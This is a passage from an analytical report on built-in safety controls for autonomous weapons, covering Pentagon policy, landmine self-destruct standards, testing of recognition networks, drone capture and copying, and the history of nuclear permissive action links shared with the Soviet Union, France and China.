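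The Pentagon's 2012 directive contained almost exactly this rule. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links, but it still requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input when it can no longer keep to its limits. A drone without a link cannot reach an operator, so it would have to stop.

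Even with a working link, an operator may have very little time to call off an attack. Suppose a drone picks a target from 500 metres away and dives at 50 metres per second, so it hits ten seconds later. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, and the order to abort takes another half second to reach the drone. The operator needs three seconds to see that the target is a bus, and the drone needs two to steer away. That adds up to six seconds, leaving four to spare. An operator could probably manage that with one drone, but not with eight diving together. The Pentagon calls a weapon "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, so any test ought to take into account the number of weapons per operator.

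### Self-destruction and the mine rule

A drone that runs out of time without attacking still carries explosives. It can blow itself up over empty ground, or disarm itself and crash. Neither method works every time, so a government that relies on them has to decide how many failures it will accept.

Rival governments have already agreed on a maximum failure rate for self-destructing landmines. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its technical annex requires states to design and build anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, for example when its battery runs out. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a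 mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, the rule allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. Those 990 still contain explosive, so someone has to clear them.

Using two mechanisms also greatly reduces the number of mines that must be tested to show that they meet the standard. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 mine in 1,000 still works, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. If the two mechanisms fail independently, it can test them separately. With 95% confidence for each, and again without a failure, it needs 29 mines to show that self-destruction fails less than 10% of the time and 299 to show that the back-up fails less than 1% of the time.

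The protocol is encouraging evidence that rivals can agree on a reliability figure for a safety feature, but weaker evidence that they meet it. It has no inspectors who test other countries' mines, and it let states with older stocks put off compliance for up to nine years. A timer in a mine is also far simpler than a recognition system. A similar rule could work for self-destruction in drones. For example, it could allow no more than 1% of munitions that end their flight without attacking to remain armed an hour later. A limit on how often drones attack the wrong target would be much harder to write, because the states would first have to agree on the test conditions.

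### Testing a weapon that learned from examples

The drone's network learned to recognise armoured vehicles from thousands of labelled pictures rather than from written rules, so engineers can measure its reliability only by testing it on more pictures and in the field. The arithmetic is the same as for mines. If the network is tested on 3,000 buses and mistakes none of them for a target, the testers can be 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the buses have to be a fair sample of the ones the drone will meet, and 3,000 frames of the same bus are closer to one test than to 3,000.

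A change of place can ruin the result even if the network performs exactly as well as before. Suppose it recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of all others:

| | Test range | City |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles present | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Armoured vehicles flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are mistakes | 1% | 51% |

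In the city, more than half of the drone's targets would be mistakes because armoured vehicles are rare there. The network would probably also perform worse in practice, since snow, smoke and unfamiliar vehicles make pictures look different from those it learned from. An enemy will also use decoys and camouflage. The Pentagon's directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" for this reason, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

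Retraining the network on pictures of snow may change how it handles sand, so earlier test results may not hold after any update. Under the directive, the Pentagon must test changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This saves work when nothing relevant has changed. But for a system that uses machine learning, moving from a desert base to an airport near a city could be a material change even if the software and hardware stay the same, and reviewers may not treat it as one.

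Since no test covers every condition, someone has to keep monitoring the weapon after it enters service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to build in at that stage than to add later.

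### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The directive's definition of failure includes software errors, human error, jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks, so a weapon that an enemy tricks into hitting a bus has failed even if it has no bugs. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not say what level is acceptable, whereas the mine protocol gives numbers in its text. The directive gives a senior research official the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

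The Department of Defense's 2012 directive referred to losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The department now refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers someone who disrupts a weapon without taking it over. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that it has tamper protection, cybersecurity and a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

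The same officials must also verify that the Pentagon can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This can conflict with the commission's aim of stopping people from changing a weapon's settings. Signed updates can meet both aims if the army can sign and distribute a correction within hours, but a slow approval process would leave weapons with a known fault in the field.

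The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and said it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

The 2023 text was still the latest version in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but it will probably be replaced soon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update President Trump ordered that month was due by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it as of December 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the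 update speeds up fielding, shortens testing or weakens human judgement over the use of force.

### Records of what the weapon did

When a drone hits the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know whether the network misclassified the image, the operator entered the wrong map square, or someone interfered. They can learn this from an ordinary log, but the unit responsible may have a reason to edit it.

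A tamper-evident log makes editing detectable. For each entry, the drone computes a short fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes entry 50, the fingerprints for that entry and every entry after it no longer match. The drone's protected chip signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key, so a forger who recomputes the chain cannot sign it. The drone must also send some fingerprints home during the flight. Otherwise, someone could delete the last minute of the log and leave a shorter chain that looks complete.

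A munition usually destroys its own log when it hits, so it must transmit the important entries before impact. This takes far less capacity than video. Ten entries a second at 200 bytes each come to 3.6 megabytes over a 30-minute flight. Jamming can still interrupt the transmission, and then the final seconds are lost.

Such a log shows only that nobody changed the entries after the drone made them. The sensors may have been wrong, and a government that controls the chip and its key could have the drone record false entries from the start. This is a serious weakness if foreign inspectors are to rely on the log, as the commission proposed, but much less serious for an army that wants to find its own mistakes.

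The directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, though it does not specify a tamper-evident log. Separate rules in force since September 2026 require software teams to record the AI models and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Investigators could use those records to trace a fault to its origin, but they would still need the flight log to learn what the drone did.

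### Escalation between machines

A fight between two navies' automated defences can escalate within seconds, even if both systems stay within their orders. Suppose each system answers an attack with 20% more fire than it received. If each reply takes two seconds, the fire is about six times as heavy after ten replies, or 20 seconds (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Neither navy could have found this problem by testing its own system alone, and neither will lend the other its software for a joint test. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence listed such untested interactions among the causes of unintended escalation, along with malfunctions and signals misread by people or machines.

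In this simple model, the exchange grows only if the product of the two factors exceeds one. If one navy answers with 20% less fire than it receives and the other answers with 20% more, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies down. One side can therefore reduce the danger by itself, although in a real battle it may lose ships while it holds back.

The commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China interrupt such exchanges by agreeing to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems for specific scenarios, including the use of nuclear weapons. It did not explain how a tripwire would work. A sensible tripwire for ships would let the automated defence keep shooting down incoming missiles but require a person's approval before it fired at the ship that launched them. The crew would stay protected while an officer found out what had happened.

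Financial exchanges have used a similar device. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied, according to a joint report by staff of the two federal market regulators. An exchange can pause all its traders at once, but no outside authority can do the same to two navies, and a captain cannot see whether the other side's tripwire exists or has been switched off.

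### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Few malfunctions are publicly documented. Armies have little reason to publicise them, and a munition that explodes destroys much of the evidence. The clearest recent cases involve boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California that summer, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks before the test, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to both software failures and human error.

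Fairly simple controls would probably have prevented both accidents. A run-time monitor with its own radar could have stopped or turned the moving boat before the collision. A switch that cuts the engine while a boat is being towed would have prevented the other accident, whatever command the software sent.

A deadlier case from 2026 was probably not a malfunction. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Operators had directed it to the station, where it used AI to select a target, apparently propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Investigators found a commercially available Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. Limiting the area where the drone could attack would not have helped, because its operators had chosen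 the station. Limiting the types of target it could attack would have prevented the strike only if the Russian operators had wanted to spare the station.

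## Would built-in controls stop autonomous weapons from spreading?

Built-in controls could slow the spread of the most sophisticated autonomous weapons, but they would do little about cheap ones, which a skilled hobbyist can increasingly assemble from parts sold online. How well controls work depends largely on whether the new owner captures a weapon to use it, captures one to copy it, receives one from another buyer or a sponsoring state, steals its software, or builds one.

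### What the drone does by itself

Most of the evidence comes from drones that are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. A pilot flies most small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones by remote control, watching through the drone's camera and steering it all the way to the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and a computer flies the last stretch. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. With autonomous target selection, the drone finds a target and attacks it without anyone's approval. Ukrainian investigators say that Russia tested such drones between May and July 2026, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*.

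Target selection is a large step beyond terminal guidance. DroneXL (2026) reported that Ukraine has people choose the targets of its long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

Greater autonomy also makes a launch lock more important. A thief who takes a remotely controlled drone needs a matching radio and a trained pilot to use it, so the radio link already works as a crude lock. A drone that finds its own targets needs neither, so the thief only has to launch it.

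### Capture and reuse

Soldiers reuse enemy drones. Russian troops who reprogram jammed Ukrainian drones have found viruses in them, according to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*. Euromaidan Press, relaying a Forbes report from 2025, described malware that could burn out a USB port, block new software or reveal the new operator's location. The claim rests on a video on social media, so the practice may be rare, but whoever installed the malware evidently thought reuse was common enough to be worth preventing.

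The TFL-1 module also has a lock. According to Velhan, the module works only with Ukrainian systems, and Russian troops cannot fit a captured one to their own drones. Nobody appears to have published a test of these claims.

Russian engineers have used explosives instead. UNITED24 Media reported that a Russian Molniya drone that came down about 40 kilometres from the front carried a hidden charge to destroy its Starlink satellite terminal if anyone retrieved it. The charge protected the terminal but not the main warhead, two anti-tank bombs that had failed to explode and were left for whoever found the drone.

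A launch lock with separate keys stops someone who captures a drone from using it as it is, but they can still replace the electronics. A workshop that already builds FPV drones would probably need days at most to do this. The lock raises the cost of reuse by at most the price of new electronics and the labour to fit them, and a TFL-1 costs only $50 to $100. On a munition with a radar seeker and a custom flight computer, the replacement could cost more than a whole cheap drone. It would then make more sense to salvage the warhead, which is still dangerous but lacks the original munition's range and accuracy.

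Another approach is to put nothing secret in the machine and accept its loss. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured a Dive-LD, a 19-foot American underwater drone (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). An American spokesman replied that the drone had already broken down and that it offered "no exquisite defense technology for anyone to exploit" (Outlook India, *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*). This approach works for a survey craft but would not work for an armed drone, because a captor can use a weapon even if it contains no secrets.

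A week later, the US military said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to take a Saildrone, an unmanned surveillance vessel. Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) reports that the military has long called the vessel's technology commercially available and not sensitive. Iranian state media said the boats were fishing boats and several fishermen were missing. If American forces will shoot to keep a surveillance vessel without sensitive technology, they would have more reason to shoot to keep an armed one, but a reliable lock would weaken that reason.

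### Capture and copying

A launch lock does not prevent copying, because an engineer can measure a drone's wings, engine and warhead without switching it on. Tamper resistance protects only the chips and software.

An American RQ-170 Sentinel stealth reconnaissance drone came down in Iran in December 2011. In October 2016 the Revolutionary Guards unveiled an armed lookalike, the Saegheh. Nadimi (2016), in *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*, thought Iran might be close to matching the original's aerodynamics but could still be years from reproducing its electronics. He added that the bombs slung under the Saegheh would ruin its stealth. Iran had a version that flew by 10 February 2018, when Israel announced that it had shot one down after it crossed from Syria, according to Janes.

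An Israeli newspaper has since counted at least five radar-evading Iranian drones derived from the Sentinel, according to Iran International's *Iran reverse-engineered US stealth drone tech* (2025). But experts still doubt that Iran has matched the original's sensors, electronics or stealth, UNN reported in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, Iran was flying a copy of the Sentinel's shape within about six years but has not fully reproduced the rest after more than fourteen.

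There is little public information about what tamper protection the Sentinel carried, so it is unclear whether that protection caused the gap. According to Nadimi, Iran's engineers also lagged in data links and in making systems work together, which could explain the gap on its own.

Iran had less trouble copying simpler aircraft. It made two versions of the ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone, and one of them flew in support of Syria's Assad government from 2013. That year Iran gave a copy to the visiting commander of Russia's air force. Nadimi could not say where Iran's original came from, because Iraq, Pakistan, Lebanon and Yemen also operated ScanEagles.

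The United States has in turn copied an Iranian long-range attack drone, the Shahed-136. A small Pentagon team reverse-engineered one that had been recovered in Ukraine. Jacobs reports in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* that this was the first time in about half a century that the United States is known to have copied foreign military technology for its own use. The previous case was a Soviet pontoon bridge. American forces first used the copied drone, called LUCAS, in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran (The War Zone, *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, 2026).

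Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shaheds in autumn 2022, so the Americans needed less than three and a half years, even counting the time before they decided they wanted such a drone. Each LUCAS costs between $10,000 and $55,000, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*. Five manufacturers are each due to make about 300 a month.

A lock on the Shahed would hardly have slowed its copying. The basic model flies to a fixed point its crew enters before launch, so it has no recognition software to extract. The American version, LUCAS, has more to protect, including software that lets several drones coordinate an attack. In October 2026 Iran's army said it had shot down a LUCAS, and the Iranian broadcaster PressTV published a photograph that it said showed the wreckage. The United States had not confirmed the loss when *Iranian Army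 Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) described the claim. If Iran has one, tamper resistance could keep its engineers from extracting the coordination software, but not from copying the airframe.

Even a short delay is valuable in a fast war. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes specialists who dismantle Russian drones to find their weaknesses. They usually need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. If tamper resistance delayed the specialists by another six months, Russia could change the design two or three more times. The same delay would matter much less against a militia that wants to hit an undefended power station, because an old design would be good enough.

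### Export and onward transfer

An exporter can sell a machine that the customer can operate but not open. Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the European company Urenco supplies plants in the United States and France with uranium-enrichment centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement that keeps classified design details from the operators.

A drone exporter could sell weapons whose authorisation expires unless the exporter renews it. A customer who gave a drone to a militia could pass on the renewals as well, so the exporter would have to notice the transfer and stop issuing them.

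Expiring authorisation would have been useful in Sudan. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had used in drone attacks there. Amnesty concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly re-exported them, which the Emirates denied. If China objected to such transfers, it could use expiring authorisation to stop them.

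But many suppliers want an armed group to have their weapons, and they will also give it the codes needed to use them. Mitzer and Oliemans (2019) list Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella organisation of mostly Shia militias, among the recipients of Iran's armed Mohajer-6 drone. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian-backed militias across the Middle East have used the Shahed-136 drone extensively.

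Some buyers also learn to make the weapon themselves. The first Russian-made Shaheds, called Gerans, appeared by the summer of 2023, less than a year after Russia started using the Iranian ones. One Russian factory now makes as many as 5,500 Gerans a month, according to FlightGlobal. Iranian locks would not restrain Russia's use of these drones, because Russia can install its own software on them.

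### Stolen software

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. This makes the theft of software much harder to detect than the theft of nuclear material. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can check that the amount of uranium-235 going in matches the amount coming out, as Acton describes, but a check of this kind can't show whether someone has copied a recognition model.

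Encryption protects the model inside a captured drone as long as no one can extract the key from the chip. Russia's developers have not always taken this basic precaution. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the computer from the drone that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station was unencrypted, and that Ukrainian investigators could read its object-recognition code. A common standard requiring encryption would have fixed this obvious weakness at little cost.

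Controls built into a drone keep customers from getting at its software, but they don't stop a thief who breaks into the developer's own computers, where engineers need a working copy to train and test. Sensitive technology has leaked from its maker before. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology they acquired illicitly from the company Urenco.

More people are also getting access to the data used to train recognition models. Russia's defence ministry has set up a service that gives drone developers data on the combat use of drones, as reported in Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Any of these developers could leak it. An armed group without its own combat footage would gain more from such a leak than a state that can train its own model. But there is no well-documented public case of an armed group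 stealing a weapon's recognition model, so the size of this danger is largely guesswork.

### Commercial parts and open software

Terminal guidance has quickly become cheap. In September 2025 the founder of The Fourth Law predicted that most drones at the front would have systems like the company's within six to nine months, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). He sells these systems, so his forecast warrants some caution. About 20 brigades were using the company's TFL-1 module by that November. By October 2026 dozens of units were flying the company's own drone with the module, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

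The company claims two to four times as many hits at about 10% higher cost, but Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. In the field, the first ten launches in one trial all hit, while a pilot in another brigade reported that about half of its first 20 strikes succeeded.

The TFL-1's manufacturer at least chose to lock it. Russia's autonomous drones used the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision. Nvidia says that it did not sell these computers in Russia, and that they are available through resale markets it cannot track. A Japanese company uses a computer from the same range to check gearboxes for defects. Nvidia has no commercial reason to fit a weapon lock to a computer used for factory inspection, and the chip cannot easily detect whether it is being used to inspect a gearbox or to bomb a petrol station.

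Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. So even a state with a large arms industry buys some of its computing hardware on the open market.

The software is just as easy to get. Anyone can download a capable image-recognition network for free and train it further on pictures of a chosen target. If the publisher built in a control, the person building the weapon could remove it or use another network.

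Makers of complete consumer drones do have some control. DJI, the largest, built in limits that stopped its drones from flying in certain areas, and in 2017 it extended these to much of Iraq and Syria while Islamic State was using its products. Users found ways around them, so such limits stop careless owners more reliably than they stop armed groups. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of the hard limits in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

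Those groups have had capable drones for years. DJI's first Phantom, which cost $629 in 2013, could hover by itself in wind, and its autopilot did most of the flying, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. In August 2025, Colombian officials said a drone attack by an armed group had brought down a police helicopter, killing more than ten officers. The Institute for the Study of War warns that other states and armed groups could easily copy the tactics Russia has developed for attacking civilians with first-person-view (FPV) drones.

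Most public reports of drone attacks by armed groups describe drones that were remotely controlled or flown to preset coordinates, not drones that chose their own targets. In 2026 the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews reported. The main obstacle for now is probably unreliable targeting, though that would not deter a group that cares little whom it hits. A Ukrainian engineer called reliable AI targeting "extremely difficult", especially when it involves recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

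### The missiles that went missing

Governments have faced a similar problem with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. From 1986 the CIA gave Afghan fighters between 2,000 and 2,500 Stingers, which home in on an aircraft's heat. After Soviet troops left in 1989, the agency tried to buy the missiles back for $80,000 to $150,000 apiece, according to Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars* (2004). In 1996 it estimated that about 600, roughly a quarter, were still missing.

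If a timer had disabled each Stinger missile two years after delivery, nearly all of them would have been useless by the early 1990s, unless somebody defeated the timer. The Stinger's battery unit is a crude equivalent because it deteriorates with age, but a competent technician may be able to improvise a replacement.

When US officials debated whether to arm Syrian rebels in the 2010s, analysts proposed anti-aircraft missiles that would stop working after a set date or outside a set area. A location lock is harder to build than a timer because a satellite receiver that a soldier has just switched on can take half a minute to find its position, and by then the aircraft may have gone.

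The idea also appears in export policy. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinates controls on arms exports. Its guidelines on portable missiles, amended in 2007, call for launch controls in new designs as the technology becomes available, provided the controls do not make the missile less effective for its lawful user. There is still no well-documented case of an army fielding a missile with a time or location lock.

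This is discouraging, because portable missiles suit locks better than drones do. An armed group cannot easily make a heat-seeking missile, so locks on factory-built ones would cover almost its entire supply. Acton makes a similar point about nuclear trade, where controls still matter partly because developing a useful enrichment technology costs at least a few hundred million dollars. Drones lack that barrier, since a guidance module for one costs less than a pair of good boots.

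### How much the locks would achieve

Suppose a militia has 100 armed drones. It built 90 from commercial parts, received six from a sponsoring state and captured four. Perfect launch locks on every military drone would disable only the four captured ones, because the 90 home-built drones would have no locks and the sponsor would supply codes for its six. The militia could build four replacements within days.

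That count understates the value of the locks if the captured drones are much more capable than the rest. Suppose each of the four can do ten times as much harm as any of the others, because it flies farther, resists jamming and recognises its targets reliably. They then account for 40 of 136 units of harm, or 29%, and the militia cannot buy replacements off the shelf. This is the best argument for using built-in controls to limit proliferation. They protect the weapons that armed groups are least able to make, and they force a captor to spend money and skill on weapons he would otherwise get free.

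But the advantage of military drones over homemade ones is shrinking. If four of an armed group's 100 drones are captured military models, and each is only twice as harmful as a homemade one, those four account for about 8% of the total harm. Nobody publishes figures on how many weapons armed groups obtain in each way, so the true share is unknown. The rapid adoption of cheap guidance in Ukraine suggests that homemade weapons are improving too fast for any lock to offset, and the people who build them have no reason to install one.

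### Would it help if Russia and China fitted locks?

Russia and China both export arms, so if they adopted American control methods, many other countries could receive weapons with those controls built in. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was already worried in 2021 about Chinese exports of armed drones with autonomous functions, and controls on American weapons alone would not affect those exports.

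Buyers may reject a weapon that its seller can switch off, so an exporter who adds expiring authorisation when competitors don't risks losing sales to them. A common standard among the main exporters could also remove that risk. They could start with a milder version in which the buyer holds all the keys. This would protect against theft and capture without letting the seller switch the weapon off, but it would not stop the buyer from passing the weapon on.

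The benefit would come slowly, because weapons already sold would stay unlocked unless their owners sent them back for refitting. The controls would also help only against thefts and transfers that the exporter wants to prevent. Iran, which has armed militias with its drones, was not one of the two countries the commission named. Even if Iran received the technology, it would have little reason to lock those militias out.

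## What happened when the United States shared nuclear controls?

As far as the public record shows, the United States has never given a rival a modern nuclear lock. It told the Soviet Union about the basic idea in the early 1960s, and after the Cold War it helped Russia keep track of its warheads. It gave no advanced locks to China or Pakistan. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares these four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

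Ding thinks the technology, as well as politics, helps explain this uneven record. One scientist can explain the idea behind a simple control to another over dinner. Sharing a complex control also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers from two weapons programmes will work that closely only if they trust each other, and they usually build that trust on less sensitive projects first.

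### How the lock moved inside the warhead

Coded locks for American nuclear weapons began with a worry about allies. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and saw a single young American soldier guarding American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, pushed for a coded lock. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online archive on nuclear command, lists a June 1962 memorandum on locks for weapons in NATO countries and a March 1963 order giving the project the highest national priority. Locks for missiles in the United States took longer. In August 1963 the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman intercontinental missile until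 officials had considered a feasibility report.

The first permissive action links (PALs) were crude. Some were combination locks much like those on a safe, and the early electrical ones were switches that kept the firing circuit disconnected until someone entered a four-digit code. A thief could try every combination in a few hours, or bypass the switch if he could reach the wires on both sides of it.

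Later locks used six-digit codes and then twelve-digit ones, and they shut down after a few wrong guesses. Some accepted several codes, so a commander could release one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Engineers also moved the lock deep inside the warhead, so anyone who wanted to wire around it would have to take the weapon apart and would probably wreck it.

Building the locks into warheads made them much harder to share. An engineer can explain the lock on a safe to a rival without knowing anything about the rival's bomb. To build a lock into a warhead, he has to know where the firing circuit runs, which parts a thief could reach, and how everything would behave in a fire. The rival would have to reveal its design to get useful advice, and the advice would reveal something about American designs. Some of the knowledge is also unwritten. An engineer who has spent years breaking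 into prototypes may see at once that a bracket leaves an opening for a drill, but be unable to state a rule that would help someone else see it.

### The idea reaches Moscow

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American or allied cities, so the Kennedy administration had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Americans also passed on the idea in briefings and through Pugwash, a network of scientists and public figures who met unofficially to discuss reducing the risk of war.

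The United States explained the principle of the coded lock to the Soviet Union and kept the circuits secret. Relations between the two governments were about as bad as they have ever been, but this hardly mattered, because Soviet engineers only needed to hear that the Americans thought the lock was practical and were fitting it to their own weapons.

The Soviet Union later built its own locks. The speech deserves little of the credit, because the Communist Party had always feared disloyal officers, so it had good reason to lock up its weapons without American advice.

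The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence dated this transfer to the 1970s, about a decade later than Ding does. The two dates may refer to different events. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental war, in which each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against unauthorised use. According to some popular accounts, the United States offered the Soviet Union its lock technology that year. McNaughton gave his speech in public in 1962, so the Soviet Union had access to the idea well before then. A detailed transfer in the 1970s would be a much better precedent for the commission's proposal than a speech, but it is far less clear what, if anything, the Americans handed over then.

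### Hot and cold with the French

France, which is not among Ding's four cases, shows how a government can help with a complex weapon without handing over a design. In the 1970s French engineers described their work to American scientists, who told them whether they were on the right track, a method that became known as negative guidance. American law tightly restricted the sharing of secret weapons data, but officials apparently felt that commenting on French ideas fell short of sharing it. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in the magazine Foreign Policy in 1989.

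This was a generous reading of the law, because a few comments can reveal a great deal. Suppose the French had eight possible designs for a component, only one of which would work, and could test one a year. They might need seven years to find it by testing, but three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify it in an afternoon, since each answer halves the number of candidates.

Negative guidance only works if the recipient has good engineers and promising designs of its own, and is willing to show them. France met all three requirements and was also an ally. The American advice went beyond safety to cover missiles and warheads, and it made the French arsenal more capable. The arrangement as a whole would therefore fail the commission's condition that a shared control should not significantly improve military performance.

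### China asks

China asked the United States for nuclear locks (PALs) several years before Ding's case begins in 1990. Hecker (2026) reports in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that in 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's Lop Nur test site. His hosts asked for help with the locks, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew, who had helped create the locks, thought the refusal very short-sighted.

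The officials' legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars its nuclear-armed members from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-armed, and China had tested one in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, but advising on a lock does neither. Neither France nor China had joined the treaty at that point, and Americans had already advised French engineers, although France, unlike China, was an ally.

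China probably needed the help. In 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues wrote a paper for DOE that drew on their contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. They concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on strict procedures to keep it safe. Its warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", so an accident that set off the explosive at a single point might have caused a nuclear blast. The unrest of the late 1980s, which ended in the killings around Tiananmen Square, had also raised doubts about who would control the weapons in a crisis.

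For a few months in 1994, cooperation looked likely. Chinese weapons scientists toured the American laboratories in February, and in October Hecker led a delegation to their academy in Mianyang. His hosts were interested in working together on warhead safety and security, among many other subjects. Hecker recommended this to DOE, along with ordinary scientific research, which he thought was the best place to start building trust. But his hosts were not fully open with him, and he did not know at the time that the academy tested a warhead at Lop Nur that same week.

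The State Department limited the exchanges to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised them. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration also withheld the locks from China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

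The restrictions kept the Americans from the people they most needed to meet, the designers who could have built a lock into a warhead. The exchanges mostly concerned guarding and accounting for nuclear material and related tasks. In 2004 the academy's former director told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees did that work.

The exchanges still produced some useful results. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, explains that both sides contributed and that no American money went to China. In the main project, completed near Beijing in 1998, the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and tracking nuclear material. China supplied the facility, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans brought physical protection sensors, an alarm display and the accounting software.

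The Americans also proposed comparing seismic readings from mines in the two countries, which would help to tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the readings might help outsiders work out the power of its past explosions. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels did later help the United States estimate the power of those explosions more precisely. Agnew had taken rock samples home from Lop Nur, with his hosts' permission, and given them to Los Alamos.

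### The Cox report

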